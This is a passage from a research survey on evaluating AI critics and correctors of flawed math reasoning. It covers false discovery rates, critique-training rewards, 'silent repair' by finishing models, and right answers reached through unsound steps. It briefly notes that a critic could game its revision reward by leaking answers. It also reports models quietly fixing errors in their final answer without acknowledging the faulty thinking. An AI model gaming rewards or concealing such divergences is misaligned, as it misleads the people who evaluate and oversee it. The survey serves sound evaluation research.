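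The false discovery rate, which shows what lies behind such a score, follows from the same quantities:

false discovery rate = (1 − v)·f / S.

For Corrector A this is 0.15/0.625, or 24%. For Corrector B it is 0.42/0.80, or about 53%, so more than half of its right answers come from unsound chains. An evaluator can't tell this from the answer score alone, and needs a sample of chains with checked steps to estimate s and f and then solve the formula for v.

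These rates are also invented, but high false discovery rates do occur in practice. Rao and colleagues had human experts re-check solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of them on problems where the model needed two attempts to get one accepted, and 49% on problems where it needed five to eight. Those were ordinary solutions that no separate model had finished, so the figures are only a rough guide for corrected chains.

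### Scoring a critique by another model's revision

Researchers have more often used a second model to score critiques. A critic comments on a solution, another model revises the solution using the comments, and the evaluator scores the revision. The revising model does much the same job as a finishing model, except that it must write the correction as well as the answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* that a critique's helpfulness is hard to measure directly. They work with computer programs, so they can run the revised program and see whether it passes its tests.

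Tang, Xiang and colleagues found that a critic can judge solutions well but help little in revising them. They trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B on critiques from a stronger model. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. Yet when Qwen2.5-14B revised solutions using the critic's feedback, accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

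They then trained the critic further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward for each critique was

R = R_j + λ·R_r.

R_j is 1 if the critic's verdict on the solution is right and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of the eight revised solutions per critique that reach the reference answer, and it counts only if the original solution was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. The weight λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps, because producing revisions takes a lot of compute, and 1 for the next 300. The table gives the percentage of right answers after one round of critique and revision. The researchers also trained a second critic, based on a version of Qwen-14B fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

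| Base model and critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critique | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Longer training, verdicts only | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Longer training, revisions added | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B, no critique | 49.1 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 55.1 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
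| Longer training, revisions added | 56.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding verdicts. For Qwen2.5-14B, adding revisions to the reward gave 1.3 to 2.1 points more than the same further training on verdicts alone. For the R1-distilled model, the final stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two tests. Better verdicts can raise these scores without better advice, because the model revises only the solutions that the critic rejects. A more accurate critic accepts more right answers and rejects more wrong ones.

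A critic could also earn the revision reward by giving away the answer. For the first stage of training, the researchers removed critiques that risked leaking the solution, but the reward formula doesn't penalize leakage. ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the wrong step, provides stronger evidence that the critiques improved. The average F1 score was 49.7 for Qwen2.5-14B without the training and 68.0 for the trained critic, even though the training used no labels for individual steps.

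Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extended the approach to tasks that have no single right answer, such as dialogue and summarisation. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), trains a critic to maximise *critique utility*, the probability that a revision based on the critique is better than the original response. They estimate it as

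CU ≈ (1/M) · Σ PS(yⱼ, y₀),

where y₀ is the original response, yⱼ is one of M revisions, and PS is 1 if a judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. In training there were five revisions per critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each one with the original twice, in opposite orders, to reduce any bias towards the response it read first.

In tests with GPT-4 as the judge, RCO raised the average utility of a critic based on Llama 3 8B from 75.8% to 84.3%. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques, without looking at revisions, lowered its average utility to 72.9%. Compared with the untrained critic, RCO also raised the share of guided revisions that were right from 58.1% to 71.0% on GSM8K problems and from 25.4% to 32.3% on MATH problems.

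However, a critique can have high utility even when the revised answer is wrong, because a revision can beat the original by being clearer. On mathematics, the RCO critic and Llama 3 70B, a much larger untrained critic, both had a utility of 76.2%, but Llama 3 70B's critiques led to more right answers (76.1% on GSM8K and 36.9% on MATH).

Yu and colleagues also asked three doctoral students to compare critiques and revisions for 200 responses. Any two students agreed on 73.5% to 79.5% of the comparisons between revisions, but on only 58.5% to 63% of those between critiques. This supports the view that revisions are easier to judge. But a critique that people like doesn't always produce a revision that they like. The students preferred RCO's critiques to the 70B model's by a margin of 50.5 percentage points, but they preferred the resulting revisions by only 19.5 points.

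### The same critic with different revising models

A critic's score can change a great deal with the revising model. The RCO critic based on Llama 2 7B had a utility of 70.0% when Llama 2 7B wrote the revisions and 92.1% when Llama 3 70B did. The ranking of critics can also change. The untrained Llama 3 8B critic was 3.6 points ahead of the version trained on preferences between critiques when Llama 2 7B revised, but 2.8 points behind when Llama 3 70B revised. These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because each model revised its own responses rather than a shared set.

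Xie and colleagues report a pattern that looks like the compression in the formula. They trained a critic called CTRL to help Qwen2.5-Coder revise programs, and also tested it with the stronger GPT-4o. The table gives the average percentage of programs that passed all their tests on three programming benchmarks.

| Critic | Qwen2.5-Coder revises | GPT-4o revises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.75 | 43.53 |
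| Qwen2.5-Coder | 39.45 | 44.09 |
| GPT-4o | 40.15 | 44.40 |
| CTRL | 41.27 | 44.75 |

The best and worst critics are 1.82 points apart when Qwen2.5-Coder revises and 0.66 points apart when GPT-4o does. On LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks, the ranking reverses. CTRL was the best of the three critics when Qwen2.5-Coder revised, at 33.2%. It was the worst when GPT-4o revised, at 33.4%, compared with 35.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder critic. Gaps of a point or two on a single benchmark are weak evidence, but the ranking of critics may depend on which model revises.

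GPT-4o's strength may not be the only cause of the smaller differences. CTRL learned to write critiques for Qwen2.5-Coder, and these may not help GPT-4o as much. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports a clear case of this on a search task. A critic trained with the model that would use its advice raised that model's success rate by 13.88 percentage points, compared with only 2.00 points for a critic trained with an earlier version of the model.

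Weak revising models can also make good critiques look useless. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave a critic with 32 billion parameters the results of running each program. With its critiques, a revising model of the same size solved 50% more problems and one with 14 billion parameters solved 9% more, but one with 7 billion solved 11% fewer. The numbers of problems were small, though. The 11% drop was probably a single problem, because all the changes reported for the smallest model are multiples of one ninth.

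Some newer designs try to separate the critique's contribution from the revising model's. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a model retries problems after being told which steps were defective, either with or without an explanation of what went wrong and how serious it was. The fuller feedback helped more, which suggests that the explanation itself was useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the revising model follows it, and the revision improves in that respect. A critic therefore gets no credit when the revising model ignores its advice and improves the response in some other way.

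## When the finishing model repairs the error itself

An unsound chain can get credit because the finishing model repairs an error that the corrector missed. Suppose the corrector accepts the flawed midpoint solution. The evaluator removes the last multiplication and passes on h = (1 + (−7))/2 = 6 and k = 3. A finishing model that follows this chain answers 18. One that checks the arithmetic finds that −6/2 is −3 and answers −9. One that ignores the chain and works out the midpoint from the two endpoints also answers −9. In the last two cases, the answer score credits the corrector with a success even though it changed nothing.

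The finishing model's reply doesn't always show whether the model detected the error in the chain or never used the chain. For example, the reply can give h = −3 without mentioning that the chain gave 6.

### Right answers after wrong thinking

The most direct measurements of this come from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, which scored each reasoning model's thinking separately from its answer to the user. In effect, the thinking is the chain, and the same model finishes it by writing the final answer. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For each one, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution, made an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible step and stopped. The researchers put this opening at the start of a model's thinking and let the model carry on. They tested Qwen3-4B and three "distilled" R1 models, which are smaller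 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A small checking model compared the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer with the reference answer.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted opening miscalculates the eggs she uses as 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, continued from there, found 10 eggs left to sell and ended its thinking at $20. In its answer to the user, it then worked through the problem again, wrote 3 + 4 = 7 without comment and gave the correct answer of $18.

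This kind of silent repair was common. On GSM8K, the R1 models gave the right answer after leaving the error in their thinking uncorrected in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, they silently repaired the error in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. It silently repaired the error in another 20.1% of GSM8K cases. The paper gives its silent repair rate on MATH500 as 10.8% in the text but 5.8% in a table.

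Silent repair also occurs in models that aren't reasoning models. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, had already found it in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They changed a number partway through a correct solution and confirmed by hand that the change would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it. They read the continuations and separated recoveries that pointed out the error from those that didn't. All three models produced both kinds.

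### Memory, re-solving or noticing

The models could have remembered the answers, since GSM8K and MATH500 are public and may have been in their training data. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings, then planted errors in the new versions. The R1 models still silently repaired 69% to 72% of the errors, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20.1% to 48.7%. Because the new problems didn't exist when the models were trained, memorised answers can't explain these repairs.

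The models may have ignored the thinking and solved the problem again, which is harder to rule out. The researchers tested for this in two ways. In one test, they hid the question, so the model had only the corrupted thinking to work from when it wrote its answer. In the other, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table gives the percentage of GSM8K cases in which the model answered correctly after wrong thinking.

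| Model | Original set-up | Question hidden | Answer refers to thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 55.1 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1, 32 billion | 74.0 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

Neither test really establishes the researchers' conclusion that the models weren't simply ignoring their thinking. In the duck example, the corrupted thinking repeats every number in the problem, including the three eggs and the four eggs, so hiding the question removes very little information. The model could rebuild the problem from the thinking and solve it again, and its printed answer does start again from the 16 eggs. The opening words in the second test don't force the model to use its thinking either. In the printed example, the model writes them and then solves the problem from the beginning.

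Asking the models to base the answer on the thinking did lower the rates. For the largest R1 model, the rate on MATH500 fell from 53.8% to 32.2%, which would be unlikely if the model had ignored the thinking. A finishing model told to rely on the chain will probably repair fewer flawed chains, but it will still repair many.

The researchers also looked inside the models for signs that they notice errors. They averaged each model's internal activations while it wrote right answers after planted errors, and subtracted the average for ordinary right answers. Adding this difference, which they call a "critique vector", back to the activations raised accuracy by about two percentage points on ProcessBench, the error-finding test mentioned earlier. It also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over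 50%. This is reasonable evidence that some ability to notice errors contributes to recovery, but it doesn't show how many of the silent repairs came from noticing the error and how many from solving the problem again.

Whether the finishing model re-solves the problem or just spots the error matters less for the answer score than for prevention, because either way it did the corrector's work. Hiding the problem may prevent re-solving, but it won't stop the model from spotting that 3 + 4 isn't 6.

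### Planted errors and natural ones

Silent repair almost disappears when models make their own mistakes. The same researchers ran the four models on the unaltered problems and again scored the thinking and the answer separately. Right answers followed wrong thinking most often with the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, and even there in only 1.9% of runs.

That percentage is low partly because wrong thinking was rare to begin with. The relevant comparison is with the runs in which the thinking was wrong. For this model, 15.6% of runs had wrong thinking and a wrong answer, and 1.9% had wrong thinking and a right answer. The share of wrong thinking that still led to a right answer is therefore

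1.9 / (15.6 + 1.9) = 1.9 / 17.5 ≈ 11%.

The next table shows the same calculation for all four models on GSM8K. The figures for planted errors are ranges for the R1 models because the paper reports only that open corrections were below 6%. These figures are based on the assumption that correct thinking nearly always led to a correct answer, as it did on the unaltered problems.

| Model | Rescued, planted errors | Rescued, natural errors |
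|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | about 35% | about 5% |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 55–59% | about 11% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77–82% | about 7% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74–79% | about 9% |

The natural figures are based on few cases. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the 11% is about 25 rescues out of 231, and the other three figures are each based on seven or fewer. On MATH500, no model had more than two rescues. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

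*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also suggests that when a naturally produced solution contains a reasoning error but reaches the right answer, it usually still includes a valid argument for that answer. Of 24 such solutions, only two lacked one.

A benchmark built on planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a corrector would do on real ones. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter R1 model finishes a set of corrected chains, 40% of which are sound, and reaches the right answer from every sound chain. If it also reaches the right answer from 55% of the unsound chains, the answer score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73. If it does so from only 11% of them, the score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.11 ≈ 0.47, even though the corrector is equally good in both cases.

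The researchers' explanation is that models don't use their ability to criticise on natural chains. But the problems also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 planted errors in every problem, and the 8-billion-parameter model could solve about 84% of those problems without help, while its natural errors come mostly from the harder ones. A planted 3 + 4 = 6 is also probably easier to spot, because the model would hardly ever make that mistake itself.

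If difficulty is the main reason, the low rates for natural errors apply only when a model finishes its own work. A stronger finishing model can often solve problems that the corrector can't, so it may repair natural errors as easily as planted ones. The results of Singh and colleagues fit this explanation, since GPT-4o reached the right answer far more often on small models' errors than on its own. So an evaluator who brings in a strong finishing model shouldn't rely on the 5% to 11% in the table.

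### Bypass, correction and propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how the result depends on task difficulty. They took solutions with right answers, changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, removed everything after it and had the same model continue. They sorted the continuations into three groups. In *silent bypass*, the model ignores the changed step and continues correctly. In *self-correction*, it flags the problem and recovers. In *error propagation*, it follows the changed step to a wrong answer.

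The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the error propagated. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

On GSM8K, Gemma reached the right answer from 96.1% of the corrupted chains, which would be its false-positive rate if it were the finishing model. It silently bypassed the error in 94.5% of the chains and pointed it out in 1.6%. On multi-step arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Llama, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, followed more of the errors. The distilled Qwen model followed far fewer than its accuracy would suggest, perhaps because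 its training on reasoning taught it to check its steps.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. The type still made a large difference on multi-step arithmetic, where changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time and misleading text 18.6% of the time. An error seems most likely to lead to a wrong answer when the remaining steps use it in a calculation.

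The split between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the propagation figures. A judge assigned those two labels, and changing its instructions moved the share of bypasses among the recoveries from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on every case of propagation, but read many of the judge's self-corrections as bypasses. They also found some scoring mistakes on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample from that benchmark, they put propagation at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The increase with difficulty remains, but it is probably less steep than the table shows.

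The GSM8K result also conflicts with the sharp drop Silver and colleagues found for Gemma 2 27B on the same dataset. Gemma 2 27B is a larger model from the same family, so the difference probably comes from the errors. Silver and colleagues had a large model rewrite something important in the first 100 tokens (short pieces of text), such as changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator in one step, and some of those changes may have had little effect on what followed. They also used only problems the model had already solved. Two benchmarks that plant errors in GSM8K can therefore measure very different false-positive rates.

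Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered most often when the chain miscopied a number stated correctly earlier, less often when a new calculation came out wrong, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. In the midpoint problem, miscopying −7 as 7 would be the easiest error to repair, because the model can look back at the endpoint. The value h = 6 would be harder to repair because the model has to recalculate it, and repeating it in the chain would give the model more reason to accept it.

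The size of the error can also matter. All three models in that experiment recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1. Jia and Mu found almost no effect of size, but they compared adding 1 with roughly doubling the number, which gives a much narrower range of error sizes when the numbers are small.

### How much of the wrong chain remains

A model is less likely to recover when it has to continue from more of a wrong solution. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured this with natural errors in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They selected 131 MATH500 problems that their models solved only some of the time. For each problem, they took a wrong solution, kept the first 10% to 90% of it, and had the model that wrote it finish it 32 times. A distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters had an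 accuracy of 50.3% when it started from scratch. Its accuracy was 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong solution, and it kept falling as the model was given more of that solution. When the model continued from the first 30% of a right solution, its accuracy was 70.3%.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, report a sharper change in individual solutions. They cut Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition at ten points and ran 16 continuations from each point. In their examples, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then dropped suddenly and stayed low at later ones. *Re²* (2026) found that, for most wrong responses, continuing from only the first 20% already reduced accuracy significantly.

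A longer opening is more likely to include the error, and it also contains more reasoning built on that error. The first effect alone would cause part of the decline in these curves, but the second probably contributes too. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that after an early mistake, models tend to write many more steps that are individually plausible and consistent with the wrong premise. In an example from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model that kept 75% of a wrong solution continued with similar wrong reasoning.

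The duck experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the error stays the same. In one version, the researchers ended the thinking immediately after the planted error, so the model answered without a wrong conclusion in its thinking. Qwen3-4B then gave the right answer on 80.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 63% when it continued thinking from the error. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model also improved, to 67% from at most 61%. The larger R1 models changed little on GSM8K, and none of the R1 models changed much on MATH500.

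An evaluator may remove the end of a corrected chain so that the finishing model can't copy the answer from it. If the chain is still unsound, this also removes some of the wrong reasoning that would have led the finishing model to a wrong answer. Cutting more makes copying less likely but leaves the finishing model freer to solve the problem itself.

### Which finishing models follow a bad chain

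Large reasoning models are good at recovering from isolated errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted single disruptions, including wrong steps and invented mathematical facts, into the correct thinking of nine reasoning models, using only problems that all nine could solve. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight continuations. Larger models recovered more often, and early disruptions did more harm than late ones, as Jia and Mu also found.

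Models have also become much better at finding errors. On the dataset by Tyen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the task, while GPT-4 located it in 17% to 62%. A recent finishing model is therefore more likely to find an error that the corrector missed.

But skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee that a model will resist misleading text. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted the thinking of 15 models with reasoning about a different question. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at mathematics, recovered on only 33.4% of the problems that all the models could normally solve, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weakest, recovered on 98.4%. These rates don't carry over directly to corrected chains, because an unrelated passage is different from an error in the right problem. But they suggest that an evaluator should test a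 finishing model on bad chains before using it, rather than infer its behaviour from benchmark scores.

Whether a model repairs an error also depends on the source and style of the chain. Silver and colleagues planted errors in openings written by each model itself and in openings written by another model. On GSM8K, the reasoning model QwQ finished correctly 66.4% of the time from its own text but only 24.0% from the other model's. R1 did almost equally well from both. They think QwQ's self-checking depends on seeing text in its usual style. A finishing model usually reads a chain written by another model, so a model like QwQ might miss errors that it would catch in its own work.

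Small changes in wording can affect whether a model recovers from an error, even when the mathematics stays the same. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters with typing errors, all three of their models recovered more often from the wrong number that followed. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a model's thinking removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and lowered accuracy. The finishing model might therefore repair fewer errors for a corrector with a confident, polished style than for one whose text looks careless, even if their reasoning is equally unsound.

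How the evaluator presents the chain also matters. Jeon and colleagues inserted instructions such as "Solve with a different way" into failed solutions. The instructions made little difference inside the model's own text but raised the success rate substantially in a new user message. This may help explain why the models in the experiment by Pal and colleagues followed weak chains so closely, since those chains were inside the models' thinking. Jia and Mu avoided asking for the answer in a separate turn because a new turn lets the model work the problem out again from the question. Most evaluators who use a second model will be asking for the answer in a separate turn.

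Rescue is therefore most likely when the finishing model could solve the problem alone, sees the question in a fresh turn, and reads a short chain with one obvious slip. The midpoint problem meets all these conditions, so a strong model would almost certainly answer −9 whatever the corrector did. The chain is more likely to mislead the model when the problem is near the limit of its ability and a long stretch of consistent reasoning follows the error, especially if that reasoning is in the model's own thinking. The type of task also matters in natural failures. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on visual puzzles, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 23.0% of cases with a detected failure, two to three times the rate of ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

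These differences help explain why correctors that share a finishing model can have different false-positive rates. The finishing model will repair many errors from a corrector that leaves isolated arithmetic slips, but few from one that takes a wrong approach and pursues it consistently. Having the finishing model solve each problem without any chain gives a first indication of how much of the score could come from that model alone.

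## When an unsound chain gives the right answer anyway

Some unsound chains lead to the right answer even when the finishing model repairs nothing. In the midpoint problem, for example, a finishing model that uses the values h = 3 and k = −3 unchanged still reaches the correct answer, −9, although both signs are wrong. Using a weaker finishing model, or telling it to rely on the chain, makes silent repair less likely but does not prevent cases like this one.

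### How errors fail to reach the answer

An unsound chain can reach the right answer when one mistake cancels another. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model, asked for 15% of 80, multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15 and writes 80 × 0.2 = 12. The product should be 16, but 15% of 80 is 12.

A single error can also leave the final answer correct if that answer doesn't depend on the value the error changed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated puzzles that combine logical rules with arithmetic in *LogiNumSynth*. In one of them, a model wrote 26,047 where the correct intermediate value was 25,913. The last step took the smaller of −69 and (88 × the intermediate value) − 96. The second number is over two million either way, so the answer is −69. Any positive whole number would have given the same result.

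Rounding and adding can hide errors too. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that comes down to finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847 but still correctly answered 3. Contest problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the wrong probability, 9/20, and the right one, 7/22, both produce 29. The product in the midpoint problem hides errors in the same way, but asking for the midpoint itself, (−3, 3), would expose both wrong signs.

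A wrong method can also give the right answer because of the structure of the problem. In another example from Mang and colleagues, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. A model mistook each of the three moves for a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct, because every two rounds return a point to where it was.

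When a question has few possible answers, an unsound chain can reach the right one by luck. On a question with four options, a random choice is right 25% of the time. If half the corrected chains are sound and lead to the reference answer, and the other half amount to random choices, the answer score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and one in five right answers comes from an unsound chain.

Open-ended questions make lucky guesses less likely but don't rule them out. Mang and colleagues argue that the answers in their benchmarks are hard to guess, because AIME answers run from 0 to 999 and answers in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, include functions and algebraic expressions. Yet their main example shows a model guessing functions. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive whole numbers n. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n)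 = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and both failed. It then tried f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, checked only the case n = 1, and correctly declared this the only solution. Guessing can work even with infinitely many possible functions, because problem-setters tend to choose problems with simple answers.

A model may also produce the right answer without being able to derive it. Mang and colleagues tested this by having a small model give only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had contained what the researchers call *miracle steps*, sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation. It was 63% where other kinds of flawed reasoning had led to the right answer.

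The researchers think memorised answers are a likely cause, though they concede the evidence is only a correlation. Having the right answer somewhere among 64 candidates is weak evidence of memory. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three-quarters of 2024, the upper limit given in the problem. These look more like informed guesses than recall.

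In the plainest cases, the written reasoning contributes nothing to the answer. Wang and colleagues print a solution by Llama 3.1 70B to an AIME problem about pairs of sets. Its seven steps are plans to derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but they contain no formula or ratio. The solution then gives the correct answer, 245. If an evaluator removes the stated answer before passing on a chain like this, the finishing model has only the problem to work from. Removing the answer doesn't help when the chain states an intermediate result without deriving it. It also doesn't help when errors cancel or make no difference, because the finishing model reaches the right answer by following the remaining steps.

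### How often it happens

Most studies report the false discovery rate, so their denominator is the number of right answers. They also look at ordinary solutions rather than corrected chains. This difference probably matters because evaluators often choose flawed chains whose final answers are wrong, so a corrector has to change the answer and can't get credit by leaving a harmless error alone.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science, and gave an early estimate of how often it reaches right answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers read its solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels, and estimated that 8% of its right answers on MATH had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The rate ranged from under 5% at the easiest level to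 30% at the hardest, but these figures are rough because each is based on at most 20 solutions. The researchers also examined problems on which the most common answer in 256 attempts was wrong but a single attempt was right. About 30% of those right answers came from unsound reasoning.

Wang and colleagues studied repeated attempts in more detail, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024. A scoring model picked the best of up to 256 solutions to each problem, and people read the selected solutions. More attempts produced more right answers, but didn't close the gap between the number of right answers and the number reached by sound reasoning. The false discovery rate was higher on harder problems. It was also much higher when any right answer among the attempts counted as a success than when the scoring model had to pick one. An evaluator who gives a corrector several attempts and accepts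 any right answer should therefore expect to credit more unsound corrections.

The rate didn't always fall as models got larger. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

Mang and colleagues had people read solutions that reached the right answer, written by two trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. The table combines the results for both versions. AMC is an easier American contest than AIME.

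| Benchmark | Right answers read | Unsound | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The researchers also tested stronger models on 32 questions, chosen because the small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts but never with sound reasoning. Each stronger model answered each question once, and people read the solutions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

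These figures show that the problem wasn't confined to small models in 2025, but they aren't general rates. The selection picks out questions whose answers are easier to reach than to derive and excludes every question the small model ever solved soundly, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary benchmark. The samples are also tiny. GPT-5's 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 31% on such questions. The readers noted that o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which made its solutions hard to assess and may have raised its count. Some flaws were fairly minor, such as GPT-5 simplifying an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero.

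For more recent models, the best evidence covers only arithmetic. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used a program to recheck the calculations that eleven models wrote out when solving the engineering problems in the *ENGTRACE* benchmark. The program flagged at least one error in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's right answers, 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B, an older model. Part of this difference arises because some models show more arithmetic than others. The program could check about ten calculations per response from Qwen3-235B but only about three from DeepSeek. An expert reviewed the flags and found that about 90% were real errors.

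But the program missed most other flaws. In a separate test, the arithmetic check and a judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that expert readers had marked in chains with right answers.

Advani reports much higher rates for three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their right answers. Judges scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. By that rule, a two-step solution with one partly flawed step fails with an average of 0.75, while a ten-step solution with one completely wrong step passes with 0.9. The reported rates may therefore depend as much on the threshold as on the models.

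### False steps and failed arguments

Whether a chain counts as unsound depends on how strict the standard is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* is mainly about how well judges check reasoning, but it also lets readers compare two standards on the same solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions to limit guessing.

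Of the 237 solutions, 83 had wrong answers, 130 had right answers and no error, and 24 had right answers but contained an error. The researchers counted any false statement as an error, even if the model later withdrew it or never used it. By this standard, 24 of the 154 right answers, or about 16%, came with an unsound chain.

The researchers then looked at how each of the 24 errors affected the solution. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or openly corrected. Seven were in side remarks. For example, one model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for its amplitude. Another seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't affect the requested result. In one of these, the same wrong factor, which could only be 1 or −1, appeared in two parts of a formula and canceled when the parts were multiplied.

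The remaining two solutions are the ones mentioned earlier that lacked a valid argument. One question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude falls. That answer is correct, but only because the added mass also lowers the frequency. The other question was how many values in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly treated two of them as equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was right because both are below 14.

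The next table applies both standards to the 237 solutions. The answer score is the share of solutions with right answers, since no separate model finished the solutions.

| | No false step | Valid supporting argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions | 130 | 152 |
| Soundness rate, v | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Answer score, S | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| False-positive rate, f | 24/107 = 22.4% | 2/85 = 2.4% |
| False discovery rate | 24/154 = 15.6% | 2/154 = 1.3% |

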